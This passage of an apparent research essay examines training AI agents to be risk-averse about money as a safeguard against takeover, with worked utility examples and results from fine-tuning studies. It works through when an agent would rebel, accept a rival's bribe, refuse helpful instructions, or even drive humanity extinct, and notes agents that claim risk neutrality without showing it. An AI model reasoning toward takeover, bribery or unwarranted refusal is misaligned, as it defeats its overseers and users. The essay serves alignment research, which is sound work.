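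A developer could combine these by paying a basic wage whether or not people accept the advice, and a later bonus if the advice proves good. But a CARA agent that is sure of $394 already has 98% of its maximum possible utility. If honest advice raised its chance of losing everything by more than about two percentage points, no bonus could make up for it, so the developer would have to make honesty almost free of risk.

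### Conflict with good goals

An agent could have good goals that conflict with caution about money. Suppose an agent cares only about saving lives and can save one for every $5,000 it spends. If it follows CARA over dollars with α = 0.01, it must be almost indifferent between saving one life and saving a million, because $5,000 already brings its utility very close to the maximum. An agent that cared about every life equally would have to be risk-neutral about the money.

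Thornley and MacAskill accept that an agent's goals and its attitudes to resources constrain each other, and their argument partly relies on this. If an agent values every paperclip equally, knows that each dollar buys one more, and chooses what best serves its goals, it can't be risk-averse about dollars. Training it to be risk-averse must therefore change its goals, its beliefs about what money can do, or its ability to act on them. They expect the goals to change, because an agent with false beliefs or poor judgement would do badly in the rest of its training. A change of goals would be welcome in an agent that wants paperclips, but not in one that wants to save lives.

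They answer that developers should not combine CARA with a goal such as maximising welfare. AI companies mostly aim for agents that follow instructions within certain limits, and an agent that cares about following instructions need not want ever more money. This reply is reasonable for assistants, but it helps developers less if they want an agent to act well without instructions, because such an agent would presumably have to care about how much good it does.

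A related worry is that the training could create a desire for money in an agent that would otherwise have none. Thornley and MacAskill agree that it might be better for an agent not to care about resources. But they doubt that developers can achieve this, since resources help with almost any goal and agents will often have to acquire them during training. They therefore prefer to shape the desire rather than hope it never appears.

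### Refusing instructions for fear of catastrophe

CARA utility is bounded above but not below. With α = 0.01, a loss of $2,000 has a utility of 1 − exp(20), or about −485 million. The agent would therefore turn down a near-certain gain of any size to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000.

The same arithmetic applies to anything else the agent measures on this scale. If it cares about human welfare, it might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people enormously but would slightly raise the risk of a terrible future. Thornley and MacAskill mention that the agent might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out such a future.

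They reply that paying the agent helps here too. An agent can use its wage to make a catastrophe slightly less bad, and under CARA utility a slight improvement matters a great deal. If the catastrophe is equivalent to losing $2,000, having $394 to offset it removes about 98% of the utility loss. So the agent mainly wants to avoid a catastrophe in which it has no wage to spend.

Suppose an instruction multiplies the risk of catastrophe by k, and an agent that obeys has a probability m of being able to spend its wage if the catastrophe happens. The risk of a catastrophe without the wage then changes by a factor of k(1 − m), so the agent obeys, roughly, if

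k < 1 / (1 − m).

If m is 50%, the agent will tolerate a doubling of the risk, and if m is 90%, a tenfold increase. But an instruction could easily raise a tiny risk a thousandfold, and the agent would then need to be more than 99.9% sure of its wage. Thornley and MacAskill say this doesn't completely solve the problem. The reply also fails for any catastrophe that money can't make better, or that stops the agent from spending it.

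The same fear could also give the agent a reason to take over, since an agent in control could prevent catastrophes. Thornley and MacAskill add to their main example an independent 20% risk of catastrophe that only a successful rebellion would remove. Rebelling leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe, with no wage. Cooperating leaves a 20% chance, made up of a 10.2% chance of catastrophe with the $394 wage and a 9.8% chance of catastrophe without it. The agent still cooperates, but only narrowly. If a catastrophe without the wage counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.09998 from cooperating and 0.1 from rebelling. A somewhat larger wage would add little protection here, so it would be better to make the wage more reliable.

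### Agents that expect to win

The proposal doesn't work on an agent that is nearly certain it can take over. If a CARA agent with α = 0.01 is sure of wages worth $800, it will rebel only if its chance of success is above 99.97%, but a sufficiently powerful agent might have that chance. The agent might also doubt that its wages are safe, because its developer could go bankrupt or another AI could take control first. Cooperation is the cautious choice only if the agent thinks it is more likely to be paid than to succeed in taking over.

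Thornley and MacAskill don't claim to have a solution for extremely powerful agents. They hope to make deals with weaker agents, including earlier training versions of the powerful ones, and to use the weaker agents' work to give later agents better goals. A weaker agent has good reasons to doubt that an escape attempt would succeed, since an apparent opportunity might be a test. The developer can also build trust by paying what it promised.

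Caution also makes an agent harder for outsiders to bribe, provided the agent trusts them less than its developer. If it thinks its developer has a 51% chance of paying $394 and a rival has at most a 50% chance of paying anything, it will refuse even an offer of the whole universe from the rival. But if it trusts the rival more, the rival can win it over for a few hundred dollars, so the developer's advantage would depend entirely on its reputation.

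Another objection, from a reader of Forethought's newsletter, was that if agents rebel only when they are almost sure to win, people may lose the warning from early, failed attempts. A risk-neutral agent with nothing to lose might try at a 1% chance of success and get caught. The reply in the newsletter was that paying an agent to reveal its goals would provide a similar warning without the damage, if the agent accepted. For example, a developer could give the agent $1,000 to spend freely and see whether it bought paperclips.

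A failed attempt would probably persuade more people than a strange purchase in a laboratory, but relying on failed attempts means accepting some chance that one succeeds. Paid confessions avoid that risk. But if developers retrained their agents until the confessions stopped, the agents might only learn to turn down the money, so developers would have to resist doing that.

### Whether the attitude survives reflection

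The recommended agent prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe. Thornley and MacAskill admit that this preference seems unwise, but they argue that the usual arguments would give even a sophisticated agent no reason to abandon it, since money pumps, the long-run argument and the many-copies argument all fail against it.

In the newsletter discussion, a reader suggested that Scott Garrabrant's "geometric rationality", which uses geometric rather than ordinary averages, might be further evidence that ideal agents need not be neutral. Thornley replied that he thinks Garrabrant's view rejects independence. If so, the view would support caution in general but not the kind Thornley recommends.

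These replies show that a CARA agent can be consistent, but not that a trained agent would stay one, because its preferences about money might be consistent with each other and still conflict with its other goals. Suppose an agent has learned to be cautious about dollars but still values every paperclip equally. When it notices that each dollar buys a paperclip, it has to revise one of these attitudes, and the axioms don't determine which. If it treats the caution as a leftover from training and the paperclips as what it really wants, it will become risk-neutral. The caution is stable only if the value the agent places on its final goals has a ceiling too.

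No real agent will follow the formula exactly, either. Thornley and MacAskill point out that calculating expected utility is often too hard, so any agent will make some inconsistent choices. They argue that an agent couldn't fix this by changing its preferences, and that following the formula loosely would still provide protection. An agent that generally preferred a likely wage to a less likely conquest would be enough for their purposes.

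### The case for neutrality

Making the agent risk-neutral about money has two large advantages when its goals are good. It gives up no expected gains, and its choices are easy to check. An auditor can multiply each amount by its probability, add up the results, and compare the chosen option with the best one available. If the log shows that the agent chose $40 over the coin flip a thousand times, the auditor knows that it gave up $10 on average each time.

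An auditor of a CARA agent also has to know α and which money the agent counts as its own. An REU agent is even harder to audit, because the auditor has to know its risk function, its other risks and which choices it was considering together. The agent that refuses seven flips and accepts eight would look inconsistent to anyone who examined the flips one at a time. Several recent models are already close to risk-neutral about small sums, so neutrality might also require less retraining.

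An audit of this kind checks the agent's arithmetic but not its probability estimates, and risk neutrality makes some bad estimates very costly. Suppose a fraudster promises a risk-neutral agent $10 million, and the agent thinks there is one chance in 100,000 that the offer is genuine. It will pay up to $100 for the offer. If it becomes ten times more sceptical, the fraudster can get the same $100 by promising ten times as much. The CARA agent with α = 0.01 would pay at most about a tenth of a cent for the same one-in-100,000 chance, however large the promised sum.

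A developer could protect the neutral agent by telling it to count any wealth above $1 million as $1 million. It would then behave neutrally in everyday choices, and promises of huge sums would no longer sway it. Its price for cooperation in the main example would also fall, from 98% of everything to about $980,000. But the agent would now be risk-averse about large sums rather than neutral. It would still maximise expected utility, with utility that rises in a straight line up to $1 million and is flat above that.

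The flat part brings back a problem that CARA avoids. Once this agent has $1 million, it doesn't value further wages, and the developer can influence it only by threatening to take away what it has. Its attitude to a given gamble also depends on how close it is to that limit, so the auditor would again have to know how rich it thinks it is.

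## Training the change and checking it

Once a developer has chosen a target, the obvious way to train an agent towards it is reinforcement learning. The agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. The method aims for the highest expected return, which is the average of the total reward:

J = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T],

where R_t is the reward at step t.

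### What the reward settles

This method maximises average reward, so it makes the agent risk-neutral about reward, but not necessarily about money. If the developer gives one point per dollar, the coin flip for $100 earns 50 points on average and the sure $40 earns 40, so training teaches the agent to take the flip. If the reward for winning w dollars is instead 1 − exp(−0.01w), the flip earns 0.316 on average and the sure $40 earns 0.330, so the same algorithm teaches the agent to take the $40.

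In both cases the reward plays the role of utility, so an agent that learned the task perfectly would satisfy independence on the training gambles. This requires the reward to depend only on the amount won. Suppose a grader instead gives one point for choosing the sure $40 over the flip, and another for choosing the 75% chance of $100 over the even chance of $100 or $40. The agent then earns the most reward by making the same two choices as the REU agent, so ordinary reinforcement learning can also teach an agent to violate expected utility theory.

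Chance variation in rewards makes small differences in average reward hard to learn. Under the CARA reward, the two options differ by only 0.014 on average, but each flip gives a reward of either 0 or 0.632. The agent would have to take the flip about 2,150 times before the difference was twice its standard error. A developer who knows the probabilities can avoid this problem by rewarding each choice with its expected utility instead of the utility of the actual outcome.

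### Objectives based on the worst results

Some training methods deliberately optimize something other than the average result. The best known measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which averages only the worst share of the results, such as the worst 5% or the worst half. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to reduce toxic replies, since many harmless replies can offset a few terrible ones in an ordinary average. The resulting models scored higher rewards than the models they were compared with on the prompts where models usually do worst.

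Now apply CVaR to dollars. An agent that maximises the average of the worst half of its results values the coin flip at $0, so it takes the sure $40. It values the 75% chance of $100 at $50, because the worst half of that gamble is evenly split between nothing and $100. It values the even chance of $100 or $40 at $40, so it takes the 75% chance. These are the REU agent's choices, because CVaR over the worst share a is REU with linear utility and the risk function

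r(p) = max(0, (p − (1 − a)) / a).

When a is less than 1, this function is flat at first, so the agent ignores improvements to its best results. With a = 0.5, the agent is indifferent between an even chance of $100 or $40 and an even chance of $1 million or $40. A developer who used CVaR over dollars would build in a cruder version of the attitude they may have wanted to correct.

Using CVaR to reduce toxicity doesn't have this effect by itself, because the results it averages are scores for replies. A model could learn to avoid its worst replies and remain risk-neutral about money. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model whose risk level can be set at the time of use, including to levels between those used in training. That would make it easier to serve users with different risk attitudes, but if the developer applied it to dollars, every level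 except the one that averages all outcomes would violate independence.

*Risk-Aware Direct Preference Optimization Under Nested Risk Measure* presents another variant, which limits how far a model drifts from its original version. A nested measure assesses risk one step at a time. In the two-coin example, an agent that applied worst-half CVaR this way would value the second flip at $0 both before and after the first toss, so it would plan to take the $40 and then take it. But this consistency requires the agent's valuation of a gamble to depend on how many steps the gamble takes. The agent would value a 75% chance of $100 at $50 if one draw settled it, and at $0 if two coin flips did.

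### Worked answers, preference pairs and steering

The simplest way to change a language model's attitude to risk is to prompt it. Wang and colleagues gave models a 13-item questionnaire on financial risk, where a higher score means more willingness to take risks. An instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.6 with a plain prompt, 14.7 with a cautious one and 42.2 with an aggressive one. The version without instruction tuning changed much less, scoring 27.8, 21.4 and 31.2 respectively. Prompts could shift the models' choices toward or away from risk but couldn't set a precise degree of caution, and adding examples to the prompt gave unstable results.

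Further training worked better. Wang and colleagues picked a target utility function, used it to answer randomly generated lottery questions, and trained models on the answers. Wang and colleagues tried CARA and prospect-theory targets, among others, and compared two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the target answer. In direct preference optimisation, or DPO, it learns from pairs of answers by reducing

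L = −log σ(β[log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − log(π(y′)/π₀(y′))]),

where y is the preferred answer, y′ the rejected one, π the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the original. σ is the logistic function, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls as the model raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's.

A third method, activation steering, changes the model's internal activity while it produces an answer, without changing its weights. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this kind of control is difficult because how a model represents risk is hard to see.

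*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods for installing CARA with α = 0.01. The researchers' post about the paper, *Can risk aversion learned at low stakes generalize*, explains why transfer between stakes matters. Future agents may recognise fake gambles, so developers may have to train them with real resources, which they can afford to do only at low stakes. But the failsafe has to work when an agent could seize everything. The researchers therefore trained models on prizes of up to $100 and tested them on prizes that could exceed $10⁷⁰. They told the models to treat such sums as a proxy for resources, because models tended to respond that the figures made no sense.

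Before training, Qwen3-8B chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", in about 2% of the astronomical cases. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to about 70%, with or without questions whose options were exactly tied. DPO raised it to 52% and activation steering to 39%. An earlier abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* describes steering as poor on Qwen and Gemma models but better on Llama.

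The transfer is impressive for such simple training, but the best models still chose the risky option about a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this isn't consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. They also trained a reward model, which scores answers instead of writing them. It ranked risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time, though ranking such reasoning is easier than producing it.

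The results also depend heavily on the model. When Dhoot and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning recipe on four newer models, the share of safe choices at astronomical stakes ranged from 12% for Qwen3.8-27B to 69% for Qwen3.5-9B. They trained each model only once, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

### Training with a written character

Dhoot and colleagues also tried a different method. They wrote a "constitution", a list of 8 to 13 first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", along with the CARA formula. A frozen copy of the model with this text in its prompt acted as the teacher. The student, which couldn't see the text, wrote answers to 960 open-ended questions about decisions, and training reduced

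log π(student) − log π(teacher)

on average for each piece of text the student wrote. The student thus learned to write without the constitution what the teacher would have written with it. None of the questions offered a menu of options with numerical probabilities, so menus were a new format for the student.

The researchers trained twelve versions of each model, with different constitutions. Describing what the model is like worked better than telling it what to do in a given situation. Adding worked examples often reduced the effect. The table gives the share of choices that were optimal for the CARA agent. The altered formats hid the decision inside a larger task, required a tool call, replaced numbers with words like "likely", or had the model divide a budget.

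| Model | Menus, untrained | Menus, best character-trained version | Menus, constitution in prompt | Altered formats, same character-trained version | Altered formats, trained on menus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 85% | 90% | 52–57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 86% | 95% | 46–50% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 87% | 77% | 46–85% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 88% | 75% | 51–83% |

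On both Qwen models, character training did much better in the altered formats than training on menus. The comparison somewhat favours character training, because each of its scores comes from whichever of twelve versions did best on the menus, while each other method had a single run. But that advantage probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 30 percentage points.

Surprisingly, the Qwen students did much better in the altered formats than on the menus. This is probably because models were told to think briefly and return only a label on the menus, but had room to calculate in the altered formats. When dividing a budget, the students typically wrote thousands of tokens. If this explanation is right, the students learned a method for making decisions more than an immediate preference, and a deployed agent with little time to reason might lose much of its caution.

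The larger Gemma model had the opposite problem. It made the right choice every time in three altered formats, but when asked to divide a budget, it put nothing into the gamble, usually in an answer of about two tokens. In another 64 questions where the gamble was slightly better, it turned down the gamble every time. In these tests it behaved like a model that simply takes the safe option. It was less extreme on menus, where it rejected the overcautious option 62% of the time, down from 82% before training.

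Gemma models also changed very little during the first few million tokens of training and then changed quickly. A developer who stopped early could wrongly conclude that the method had failed.

### Training towards neutrality

All of these targets are cautious, but a developer might want a risk-neutral agent. As a control, Dhoot and colleagues trained one version of each model with a risk-neutral constitution. It replaced the CARA formula with u(x) = x and described the model as choosing the coin flip over a sure $40, but choosing a sure $500 over a 75% chance of $600. The table compares each model before and after this training. In the menu questions, the options maximised either CARA utility or expected value, so how often a model chose the higher expected value shows how risk-neutral it was.

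| Model | Risk-neutral answers about itself | Menu choices with the higher expected value | Answers favouring immediate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% → 75% | 56% → 60% | 55% → 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52% → 84% | 81% → 81% | 33% → 28% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% → 83% | 90% → 87% | 25% → 6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 51% → 84% | 86% → 89% | 7% → 4% |

The training greatly changed how the models described themselves but hardly changed what they chose. Three of them already preferred the option with the higher average most of the time, so they had little room to improve. Qwen3.5-9B had plenty of room but improved by only four percentage points. A developer therefore shouldn't accept an agent's claim to be risk-neutral as evidence that it is. The training used only one constitution, which was intended as a control and not as the best way to produce risk neutrality. Training on worked answers that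 calculate expected values might do better, especially since recent models already seem to be moving towards choosing by expected value.

A second control described a risk-seeking character with utility exp(αx). It reduced the larger Gemma model's share of safe choices from 14% to 3%, so the constitution method can make a model more risk-seeking as well as more cautious. Both control targets are consistent with expected utility theory, as CARA is, and the three differ only in the shape of the utility curve.

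### Whether independence improves

An agent trained toward a target that satisfies independence may still violate independence. Suppose an agent acquires the CARA utility curve but keeps its old risk function, r(p) = p². It still prefers the sure $40 to the coin flip, and it now prefers the even chance of $100 or $40 to the 75% chance of $100. Both choices match the CARA agent's, as do its answers to all three sample menu questions that Dhoot and colleagues print.

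But this agent still violates independence, because its switching amounts are $17.20 in the plain choice and $30.57 in the mixed one. If $25 replaces the $40, it makes the same contradictory pair of choices as before, so the developer would have only moved the contradiction from $40 to smaller sums.

None of these studies used paired choices that isolate the independence axiom to test a model before and after training. The closest evidence is about other kinds of consistency. Wang and colleagues fitted utility functions that predicted 94% of the instruction-tuned Llama model's choices, but only 70% for the version without instruction tuning. For a pair of Qwen models, the figures were 83% and 75%. Instruction tuning may have made these models' choices more orderly, or it may only have made them less random.

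Dhoot and colleagues tested transitivity by asking models which of two people, places, objects or ideas they felt more positively about. Character training left transitivity nearly unchanged. But these comparisons don't involve lotteries, and an REU agent's preferences are transitive anyway. The Qwen models expressed weaker preferences after training, but so did the controls, so the training method probably caused this rather than the cautious content.

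An agent that makes better choices after training may not have learned a better decision rule. Huang and colleagues found that instruction tuning often lowered bids in the St. Petersburg game and reduced some visible errors, but left most of the response patterns behind those bids unchanged.

A developer could address independence more directly by including pairs of plain and mixed choices in the training data. To train towards a particular utility curve, it would label both choices in each pair with that curve's answers. Alternatively, it could reward the agent for switching at the same sure amount in both choices, whatever that amount was. This second method would correct the inconsistency without deciding how cautious the agent should be. But the agent could also earn the reward by always taking the option with the sure amount, so the training set would need some sure amounts low enough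 that refusing the gamble was clearly a mistake.

### Checks after training

The first check is to measure both switching amounts again, using questions and probabilities that the agent didn't see in training. An agent trained towards CARA with α = 0.01 should switch at about $38 in both choices, and a risk-neutral one at $50. Training has failed if the amounts have moved but a gap between them remains. The gap may be small: an agent with linear utility and r(p) = p^1.2 switches at $43.53 and $48.30, a smaller difference than the $7 shift that rewording alone can cause in one recent model. To tell a remaining violation from noise, the developer therefore needs to repeat the questions many times and also put them to the untrained model. The developer can also repeat the test with free forecasts, which the agent should no longer pay to avoid.

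Testing the agent in new formats shows whether it learned an attitude or a way of answering. When Dhoot and colleagues asked models trained on menus to divide a budget, many answered as though they were still choosing from a menu. The fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B typically put the whole budget into the gamble, in an answer of about nine tokens. A developer training for risk neutrality could easily mistake that for success, so the tests should include budgets where the risk-neutral answer is to invest nothing.

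The agent should also be tested on whether it acts on its preference when using real tools. In the tool-call format, Qwen3.5-9B made the CARA-optimal choice 73% of the time before training and 63% after fine-tuning on menus. Even these tests used single choices with stated probabilities. A stronger test would give the agent a small budget in a closed environment, let it estimate the risks itself, and compare its written recommendation with its recorded purchases. An agent might fail by recommending the reliable supplier and then ordering from the cheap one.

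Developers should also test the agent at larger stakes. Leading models grow more cautious as sums rise, so Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that no experiment at a single scale can describe their attitude to risk. In their example, a risk-neutral fund manager tests a model with a small sum before trusting it with the whole portfolio. The model could be perfectly risk-neutral in the test but more cautious than the manager wants with the portfolio. With a CARA agent, the worry is instead that it will become less cautious as the prize grows. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models more cautious at higher stakes, citing Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025). If so, later safety training could undo a correction, so the developer should repeat the checks on the version it releases.

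Questions near the agent's indifference point test how cautious it is. With α = 0.01, it should choose the coin flip over a sure $37 but take a sure $39 instead of the flip. A risk-neutral agent should switch between $49 and $51. If the agent takes the sure amount both above and below the indifference point, it has learned to avoid gambles in general, as the larger Gemma model apparently did.

Such questions need careful design, because a wrong answer may not show which mistake the model has made. In the first sample from the benchmark's set on excessive caution, one option is an 82% chance of $749. The other has an 86% chance of paying something and averages about $1,670. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 narrowly prefers the first. An overcautious agent prefers the second because it is more likely to pay, but so does a risk-neutral agent, because it pays more on average.

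Lastly, the developer should check for unintended changes in behaviour. All four models that Dhoot and colleagues trained to be cautious became more likely to favour immediate reward. Of the 48 cautious versions, 47 chose immediate reward more often than the original model did. In the larger Gemma model, the share of answers favouring immediate reward rose from 7% to between 12% and 52%. This matters for the plan to pay agents, because an agent that cares less about future wages needs a higher wage to cooperate.

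Something other than the cautious content may have caused the changes. One control, which described the keeper of a small mineral museum and didn't mention risk, raised answers favouring immediate reward from 33% to 53% in Qwen3.8-27B, but not in the larger Gemma model. It also raised wealth-seeking answers to about 93% in all four models. The risk-seeking constitution, in which no amount of resources would ever be enough, reduced wealth-seeking answers from 81% to 27% in the larger Gemma model. These unexpected changes suggest that a developer should train an unrelated character for comparison and confirm any worrying result in realistic tasks.

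Training an agent to be cautious with its own resources can also make it cautious with a user's. After training on menus that included tied options, the larger Gemma model made CARA-optimal choices with a user's money 81% of the time, up from 21%. The character-trained version, whose constitution limited its caution to its own resources, did so 26% of the time. To test for this, a developer can offer the agent a choice between a sure $40 and a gamble with a higher average return, once with its own money and once with the money of a user who has asked for the highest average return. If the agent takes the $40 both times, it is applying its own caution to the user's money.
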